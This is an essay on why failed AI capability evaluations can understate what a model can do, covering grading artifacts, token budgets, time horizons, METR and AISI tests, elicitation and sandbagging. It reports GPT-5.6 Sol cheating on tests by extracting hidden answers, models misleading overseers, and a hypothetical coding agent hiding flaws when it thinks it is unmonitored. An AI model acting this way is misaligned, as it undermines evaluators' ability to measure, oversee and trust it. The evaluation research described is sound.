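The usual grading methods are quite crude. One compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, rather than grading what it would write. Another looks for an answer in a fixed format and marks anything else wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under the first method, depending on the template. Guessing would score about 25%, so a tester who used the worst template would have concluded that the model knew no science. When the researchers graded by meaning, its average score was 90% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

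Grading by meaning doesn't always require a language model. On a set of competition maths problems, the ordinary grader simplified algebraic expressions before comparing them, and it gave rankings about as steady as the second model did.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of grading. This holds for average scores, but less well for single questions. When people graded the answers to a sample of questions, the model was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for 73% of the questions. In GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found a similar pattern with meaningless text.

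*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, October 2025) seems to contradict these results, but it tested a different kind of change. It found that two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on school science questions when the questions were reworded. On the easier set, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 84% and Mistral-7B from 84% to 74%. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions but not the question, whereas Navarro Carranza reworded the question but not the answer options, and a model could easily handle one of these changes and do worse with the other.

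There are also reasons to doubt the size of the drop. Each small model reworded the questions for the other, and Navarro Carranza found by inspection that some rewrites had added or lost information. A fall of 6 points on 300 questions is a net loss of 18 correct answers, so a small number of spoiled questions could account for much of it. The models also had to reply in a rigid format of at most 32 tokens, with no room to reason first, and some errors appear to come from the format. On the other hand, when a rewrite repeatedly failed the automatic checks, the test kept the original question, which would make the drop look smaller than it was. All four comparisons went in the same direction, so small models probably are somewhat sensitive to wording, but how sensitive is unclear.

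Neither study tested a leading model of its time, let alone a current one. The best recent evidence is that GPT-5.5's average scores stayed steady when invented words came before the questions, but that is a different kind of change from a paraphrase.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most public argument about whether a test or a model was at fault began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper used four puzzles, which could be made harder one step at a time, to test models that reason in writing before they answer. Two of the puzzles caused most of the dispute.

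In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the river crossing puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the easy versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. They also wrote less as the puzzles became too hard, although most of their token budget remained. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

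Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the tests were to blame. By Lawsen's own account, Claude Opus wrote most of the comment. The strongest objection was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have received no credit.

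Lawsen's objection about length is weaker. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about 10 tokens to write, so the 8,191 moves for 13 disks need about 82,000 tokens. The models could write at most 64,000, so none could have passed that test. But the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and most of the models had already collapsed by then. In the first version of the objection, Lawsen put the limit at about seven disks by assuming that the models wrote out the growing list of moves again at every step, which readers pointed out they don't do. In the corrected version, Lawsen argues instead that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

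Apple's revised paper drops the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It also gives evidence against the explanation that models failed because they cut their answers short. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255. If a model had only cut its list short, the moves it did list would have been correct.

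Another explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all T tokens right with probability p^T. At one error per 1,000 tokens, only about 8% of eight-disk solutions would be perfect. Shojaee and colleagues tested part of this explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token. It then failed at eight disks, whereas with normal sampling it had solved 18% of those puzzles. Random sampling therefore did not cause the failures, although a model can also make errors when it always picks the most likely token.

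Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and found fault with both sides. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position already reached. This kept each answer short, but the model still mostly failed with about eight disks or more. Having two copies of the model work together made the results worse, because they often moved the disks back and forth without making progress.

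When the river crossings were solvable, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with small groups in a boat for two, including three pairs, the size at which the Apple researchers say their models had mostly collapsed. It struggled with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves obey the rules. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

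The two sides also disagreed about what counts as solving a puzzle. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, though there were few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and probably appeared in the training data, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. Even when they had given the models the full method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size. These findings are compatible, because the models of 2025 could know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi and still be unable to carry out hundreds of exact steps without running code. That failure hardly matters to someone who needs the moves and can run a program, but it matters more for work in which the model has to keep track of a long procedure without tools.

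After the corrections, the collapse on larger river crossings disappears, and only some models collapse at three pairs. The difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks persisted after a change of model and a change of format. That is good evidence of a limit in mid-2025 models, but it cannot show where current models would fail, because newer ones have replaced every model in the dispute.

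### The statistics of *GSM-Symbolic*

Some of the same Apple researchers had started a similar argument the year before with *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the claim that models match patterns instead of reasoning. They turned school maths problems into templates and generated new versions by changing the names and numbers. Besides the large drops from adding irrelevant clauses, they reported that scores varied noticeably between versions and fell when the numbers changed.

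In November 2024, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as a case study in what goes wrong when researchers skip basic statistics. Some variation between versions is bound to occur. A model with the same chance p of solving every question will have scores on sets of n questions with a standard deviation of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 100, the standard deviation of the score is 3 percentage points. Over 50 such sets, the lowest score would typically be about 83% and the highest about 96%, even though the model's ability stayed the same. A reader who saw only those two scores might well think that changing a few names had confused the model.

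A small fall in the average score is just as hard to interpret. The difference between two scores near 90% on separate sets of 100 questions has a standard deviation of more than 4 points, so a drop of 3 points could easily be chance. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a real drop may come from calculation errors rather than a failure to understand the problem.

The effect of irrelevant clauses was far too large in the worst cases to be due to chance, but its cause is still an open question. People might make the same mistake, because the clauses seemed relevant and pupils learn to expect that a school problem contains only facts they need. It would be useful to know how often they do. The answers that Qu and Gomes recovered already count against the claim that the models cannot reason at all.

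*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes that people still commonly refer to the original paper, whose figures describe models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.5's steady performance suggests that irrelevant text now harms results much less on average, though invented words are probably easier to ignore than a plausible sentence about the problem.

### Checking a failure step by step

These disputes would have been shorter if the testers had checked their failures before interpreting them. The checks below start with the faults that would make later checks pointless. For example, if a question's answer key is wrong, resampling the question will only repeat the false failure.

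1. Confirm that the question has an answer and that the key is right. Somebody who has not seen the key should solve it, or a program should search for a solution, which would have exposed the impossible river crossings at once. For long tasks, testers can see whether people succeed with the same tools, as Shah and Ozgur did. This step rules out wrong keys, impossible tasks and questions with several defensible answers. Confident failures are a good place to start. In the work by Zhai and colleagues, the mismatch between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy fell by more than half on the corrected questions, so the old key had often marked it wrong when it was sure of its answer. Testers should check some of the passes too, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score.

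2. Grade the answer again by its meaning. A person or a second model compares it with the official answer and ignores format, units written differently and harmless rounding. This rules out a rigid grader. It is also the time to separate wrong answers from refusals and from answers that broke off in the middle, since these need different explanations.

3. Run the same input again, perhaps 20 times. This rules out a single unlucky sample. If the model succeeds in some of the runs, it can do the task but is unreliable at it, and the share of failures estimates f(x) for this input. If it fails all 20 times, its chance of success is probably below 14%, with the usual 95% confidence. That is still high enough to matter to somebody who can make hundreds of attempts.

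4. Reword the question without changing the problem. Testers should write several versions in advance, have a person confirm that each has the same answer, and count the results for all of them. This rules out an accident of phrasing. Keeping only the version on which the model does worst would start a new search for failures.

5. Raise the limits on tokens, time and tool calls. If the model now succeeds, the limit caused the failure. More room is unlikely to help when the first error comes long before the limit, as it did in the Tower of Hanoi.

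6. Read the transcript and find the first wrong step. A score of zero looks the same whether the model misunderstood the rules, received an error message from a broken tool, decided to stop writing or made a slip in the arithmetic. This step rules out causes that the score hides, and it often shows which of the earlier steps to repeat. The Apple researchers' best reply to Lawsen came from locating the first wrong move.

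7. Test the model on fresh questions of the same kind. The original question is in the collection because the model failed on it, so it gives an exaggerated picture of the model's weakness. The testers should write perhaps 30 new ones before seeing any results, check their keys and count every outcome. If the model gets 28 right, the first failure was mostly a peculiarity of one question. If it gets five right, the testers have found a kind of problem that this model, used in this way, usually cannot solve.

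## How do faulty tests make a dangerous model look incapable?

A developer may report that a new model failed a dangerous capability evaluation, and conclude that it lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards. Whether this follows depends on how many of the failures were artifacts. Let p be the model's chance of success in a sound test run by people who use it well, and let a be the share of would-be successes that faults in the test spoil. The testers will then record a success rate of

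p × (1 − a)

which can never be higher than p. If the model succeeds in 10% of attempts, p is at least 10%, and it is 20% if faults spoiled half of the successes. If the model never succeeds, p may be zero, or the faults may have spoiled every attempt that would have worked. A genuine success therefore sets a lower bound on the capability, but a failure by itself sets no upper bound.

Many kinds of fault can make a dangerous model look incapable, including wrong answer keys like those in the chemistry and biology questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own safety tests and found problems that included refusals and faults in tool use. Neither is good evidence about the dangerous skill itself, since a criminal may get around the refusal or have tools that work.

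### Token budgets

One such fault is a token budget that is too small, and researchers have measured its effect in particular detail. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI ran with Irregular, another organisation that evaluates models. Until late 2025, larger budgets rarely changed the results, because many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. AISI's narrow cyber tasks each test a skill such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. Models solved about 8% of these tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

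Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. A tester who stopped at 2 million tokens would miss five-sixths of the successes seen at 50 million. At the 50 million limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which would hardly deter a serious attacker. Testers pay much more in total, because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

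AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore recommends replacing the single score with a capability curve, which shows the success rate at every budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound.

A cap on tokens affects long tasks first. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each task with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. If a one-hour task needs at least 1.5 million tokens, a 20-hour task needs between 12 and 30 million. A cap of 2.5 million would not affect the one-hour task but would make the 20-hour task impossible, however skilled the model.

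One of AISI's own tests, The Last Ones, fits this pattern. It simulates an attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Long tasks like this matter especially for judging danger because a real attack usually takes dozens of steps across several machines. However, individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, which AISI has tested only in cyber security and software engineering.

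### Time horizons

Testers often summarise a model's results as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model should succeed with a stated probability. METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

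chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% time horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. It also averages over tasks that may suit the model very differently. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a model may be able to do a dangerous task every time even if the task is well beyond its horizon.

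These estimates depend heavily on the token budget. The best models in AISI's cyber tests had an 80% horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the recent trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more than older ones from extra tokens. That would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months. Tests with the smaller budget therefore underestimate both what models can do and how fast they are improving.

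AISI uses the smaller budget to track progress even though it knows this produces low estimates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains that a fixed cap allows fair comparisons over time. Without the cap, the newest models passed so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap is sensible for measuring a trend, but a reader could easily mistake the result for an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

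The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI's longest task in May took 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure is an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few people had been timed on them. AISI's later analysis used a penalised fit, a standard way to keep such estimates finite when a model passes nearly every task.

Failures on easy tasks can also distort the fitted curve. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon for the best models. Failures on shorter tasks presumably lowered the estimate. METR (2026) reports that the curve for its own software tasks is very sensitive to results on the easiest ones. Failures on those tasks tend to flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. Fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80%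 horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by up to 35%. A few broken easy tasks could therefore make a strong model look much less reliable than it is.

Broken tasks distort results most when testers want to know what a model can do almost without fail. If 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass, a perfect model will score 98%. METR (2026) points out that every model's 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, would then be measured as zero. METR estimates that measuring this horizon properly would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them.

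ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in human completion times affects time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend may therefore be fairly robust to errors in human timing, but AISI's results show that it changes with the token budget.

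The same proportional increase in a time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a few spoiled attempts could greatly change the horizon of a model in the 2-to-30-minute range.

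### Where more computation did not help

Larger budgets don't always reveal hidden ability. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared scores at the budgets testers typically use with scores at larger ones. The table gives the average gain for six models:

| Test set | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
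|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two sets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the software tests are unsurprising, because the usual budgets were already large. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, yet all six models' scores had levelled off within it, and 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference.

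AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model that runs a program or tries to break into a computer can see whether it succeeded and use the result to decide what to try next. A medical conversation gives it no such feedback. The cyber results may therefore not apply to biology, where useful feedback can be slow or require a laboratory.

Even the flat HealthBench curve does not prove the models had reached their limit. When McFadyen and colleagues let them submit several answers and counted the best, the share of runs with an above-median answer rose by about 14 percentage points. The models could evidently do better than their first answers but did not reliably end on their best one. The researchers suggest that the flat curve could reflect missing medical knowledge, a grader that no longer separates good answers from better ones, or a set-up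 poorly suited to the task. A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit than a single low score, but only for the kinds of extra effort the testers tried.

Testing only a developer's newest model can also miss dangerous capabilities. According to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set, so an older model may succeed at a dangerous task that the newest one fails.

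### The industrial-control test that Claude Mythos Preview failed

A long test can also hide a skill if the model must first get past an unrelated obstacle. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an example from tests of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. AISI used two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average.

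Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting through the IT part of the range and, if it does, a 90% chance of completing the industrial part. Its chance of completing the whole range is 5% × 90%, or 4.5%, so it would fail ten attempts in a row about 63% of the time. A model with no industrial skill would always fail all ten. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a model is an expert in industrial systems or a novice.

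Testers could measure v directly by starting the model inside the industrial network. This is the right test if the threat model includes criminals who can handle the IT part themselves or buy access. If the attacker depends on the model for everything, the result for the whole range is more relevant, and the model's trouble with the IT part offers some protection. But a better model or a larger token budget can remove that protection. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit.

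By May 2026, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. This doesn't prove that the earlier version had the necessary industrial skills, because Anthropic may have changed more than how the model handled IT. But within weeks, the first result no longer showed the limit of what Mythos Preview could do. Both versions had the same name, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some tests had used the weaker one, which made comparisons with other models misleading.

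AISI's ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize Mythos Preview for actions that would set off an alarm. The model's successes set a lower bound on what it can do against small, poorly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### METR's spurious failures

In 2024, METR tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which were among the first models to reason at length before answering. They did no better than the best public model METR had already tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. This was because it had classified many of the failures as spurious, and only a few days of work had substantially improved o1-preview's performance as an agent. When METR later tested o1 itself, it had access only to an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

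A METR researcher described the label "spurious" as broad and estimated that, in earlier models, a small effort would have fixed only about half of the problems that received it. If a model passed 40% of its tasks and 70% of its failures were spurious, fixing half of the spurious failures would raise its score to at most 61%, and fixing all of them would raise it to at most 82%.

METR has since built checks for such problems into its method. Before the main test, it tries the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, chooses a program to manage the model's tools and fixes any spurious failures it can. It then runs the model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model had enough tokens. People also review runs in which the model may have cheated.

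### Cheating and the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating was the main difficulty when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

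METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as incapable of every task on which it cheated, though it might have completed some of them without cheating. The estimate of 11.3 hours is therefore probably too low, unless METR missed enough successful cheating to offset this effect.

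Counting cheating as success has the opposite fault of giving the model credit for work it did not do. The resulting estimate of more than 270 hours is also far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers estimates from these tasks unreliable. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours.

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon. The remaining tasks are also a biased sample if the model cheated most where honest work was hardest. The resulting estimate has a confidence interval that extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time human work, so it sets practically no upper limit on the model's ability.

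More attempts with the same tasks would not necessarily settle the matter. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so a slightly different prompt might have changed all three numbers. In a test of hacking skills, some of the cheating would itself be evidence of ability, because a model that breaks into where the test's answers are stored has shown some hacking skill even though it failed to follow instructions.

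METR still reached a conclusion about the risk, using further test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, so it did not expect the model to make fully automated AI research possible or to reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This is a reasonable way to argue for an upper bound on a model's capabilities when the main test fails, but it depends partly on the developer's own scores. A model that broke sharply with the trend would also be the hardest to recognise this way.

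In November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. People did the grading, so a rigid answer key cannot explain the failure. This makes it better evidence of a real weakness than a failed automatic check would be, though the instructions or the budget could still have contributed.

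### Old models and weak set-ups in published research

Published research can underestimate AI in a similar way, even when each paper reports its own results correctly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used a language model to screen 112,303 papers and found 18,574 that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one then available, using an index that combines many test results and sets GPT-5 at 150 points.

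The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model was still GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Fewer than one in five of the papers available in full gave test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. But researchers who record their dates may choose their models more carefully, so the smaller figure may not apply to the other papers.

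Many papers also leave out the settings that determine how well a model performs. Of 524 papers available in full that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether it was switched on. Small losses from poor settings can compound. If nine choices, such as the prompt or the available tools, each independently cut a model's performance by 10%, only 39% of it is left.

Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of a coding test on which a strong model's score falls from 80.8% to 9.9% after nine such downgrades. Six of the nine steps are estimates from similar comparisons, and several include a switch to another model, so the example does not measure the effect of settings alone.

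Of the abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. It may be correct that GPT-4o mini, without tools or extended reasoning, gives poor answers about laboratory work. But if the abstract reports this as a limit of AI, an official assessing biological risks could wrongly conclude that current models perform equally poorly.

Papers with negative conclusions used models about as far behind the best as papers with positive ones, so the audit does not support the idea that disappointing results come mainly from outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and they caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". Some of the failures would surely recur in the best current models. The audit covers ordinary professional uses of AI, so it does not estimate how often tests for dangerous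 capabilities are wrong.

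## How much elicitation is needed before failure counts as evidence of inability?

A developer who wants to conclude from a failed test that a model could not help with a serious harm needs four premises:

1. The test covers the skills that the harm in the threat model requires.
2. The testers tried at least as hard to make the model succeed as the people in the threat model would.
3. The model was not holding back.
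4. The conclusion allows for better tools and methods that people develop after the test.

Nobody can be certain of any of these, so the strength of the argument is a matter of probability. Let c be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and let r be the chance that the testers would bring it out if it were there. If the model fails, the probability that it has the capability anyway is

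c(1 − r) / (c(1 − r) + 1 − c)

Suppose c, the probability before testing that the model has the capability, is 50%. If r, the probability that elicitation would reveal the capability if the model has it, is 95%, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 5%. If r is only 10%, a failure lowers it to 47%, so the developer has learned almost nothing about whether the model has the capability. The score is the same in both cases, so the developer needs other evidence to estimate r.

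In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can never set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because no principled method shows whether the elicitation was good enough. They accept that testing could in principle rule out misuse by people if the testers reliably outperform the attackers. They are right that failures cannot prove inability, but a developer may only need to show that the model is unlikely enough to have the capability.

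### Choosing a test that an attacker could not avoid

The best test for showing inability is easier than the real harm and measures a skill the harm requires. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used simulated computer networks simpler than those of real companies. They point out that a good score would not show that a model was dangerous, but a poor score strongly suggests that it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own.

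The inference is much weaker if an attacker could skip the tested step, do it without the model, or use a method the testers never considered. Barnett and Thiergart expect unconsidered methods to become a bigger problem as models acquire strengths that people lack. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice a biological threat that human experts had missed. More testing of the same skills would not reveal this gap, so the premise depends on how well experts have worked out the threat model.

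### Methods of elicitation

Testers can improve a model's performance with better prompts, with tools and agent software, with repeated attempts, and with further training. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, though a stronger one doesn't always make a weaker one unnecessary.

Prompting shows what a persistent user could get from the model without modifying it. A tester might ask the model to plan before answering, show it some solved examples, or write the first few words of its answer. Small details of a prompt can matter, so a better prompt may exist however many the testers try. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

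Tools and agent software help when a model has the relevant knowledge but cannot act on it or check the results. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers ran the same model with different agent software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

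Repeated attempts reveal abilities that a model shows only some of the time. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman reports that a model's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model they studied would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would probably attract attention by doing so on somebody else's live system.

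Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct examples. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task many times, and training reinforces whatever succeeds. Either method can remove a refusal or a bad habit that no prompt overcomes, but neither shows how much the model would gain from better tools.

Training can also give a model a new ability, so a high score afterwards doesn't prove that the ability was there before. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, which is far too weak to plan this, could probably learn to do it. The amount of training needed helps show whether an ability is new. A model that writes good programs after one correct example must already have been able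 to program, whereas a model that needs 10,000 examples may have learned to program from them.

### What people could do with a model, and what the model might do by itself

How hard testers must try depends on which of two risks they want to limit. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes between setting an upper limit on what people could make a model do and on what unusual inputs might trigger.

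For the first purpose, the testers stand in for the attackers, and the argument depends on how the two groups compare in labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors who try to get a model to help with terrorism. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who would attempt the same thing, and each is probably more skilled. They can also use any better method that outsiders publish. So if the contractors fail, lone terrorists would probably fail too.

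The comparison is less reassuring when the attacker is a state. Barnett and Thiergart note that governments keep their abilities secret, so testers cannot easily tell whether they have matched those abilities. Testers have one advantage because they can retrain a model whose weights the developer keeps private. They lose this advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

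For the second purpose, there may be no attacker. Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent could hide flaws in the company's software without anyone noticing. The agent does badly when testers ask it to try. Months later, something in its work leads it to treat the situation as unmonitored, and it hides flaws far more skilfully than it did in the test. The testers needed an upper limit on what the model could do, including things nobody knew how to make it do. When 100 contractors fail to elicit a behaviour, that is good evidence that similar people would fail too, but much weaker evidence that the model is incapable of it.

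### Whether the model is holding back

A model can score below its ability, most often because it refuses to answer. On one set of biology questions, the OpenAI model that Wallace and colleagues studied scored zero as released because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained to stop refusing and to do well in biology scored above the human experts.

Developers therefore often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they train to comply with every request. Redwood Research argues that this training should remove a general reluctance about harmful subjects, since that reluctance would show up in many of the training tasks. It might not remove sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) if the model underperforms only on the few tests that matter most.

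Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence that a model is not sandbagging: it cannot work out that doing badly would serve its aims, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or it does well on easy tasks and worse on hard ones, as an honest model would. If a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its results may stand out from these score patterns, while ordinary training will probably remove the behavior if it sandbags on many.

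When Redwood Research wrote this, it thought models were barely capable of the necessary reasoning, which is no longer a safe assumption. GPT-5.2 could identify practically all conventional tests as tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites recent cases in which models under evaluation broke into outside systems while misleading their overseers. This doesn't show that models commonly sandbag, but developers now have more reason to check. Trends and patterns are also little help for unfamiliar skills, since nobody knows what a model would score without sandbagging.

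### Experiments with models that hide a known skill

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by hiding a skill in a model and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models, training a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could tell how much of the hidden ability each elicitation method recovered without the password.

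Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each correct answer is a single letter, which carries little information. Fine-tuning on examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance. When the researchers lacked good examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still often recovered most of it.

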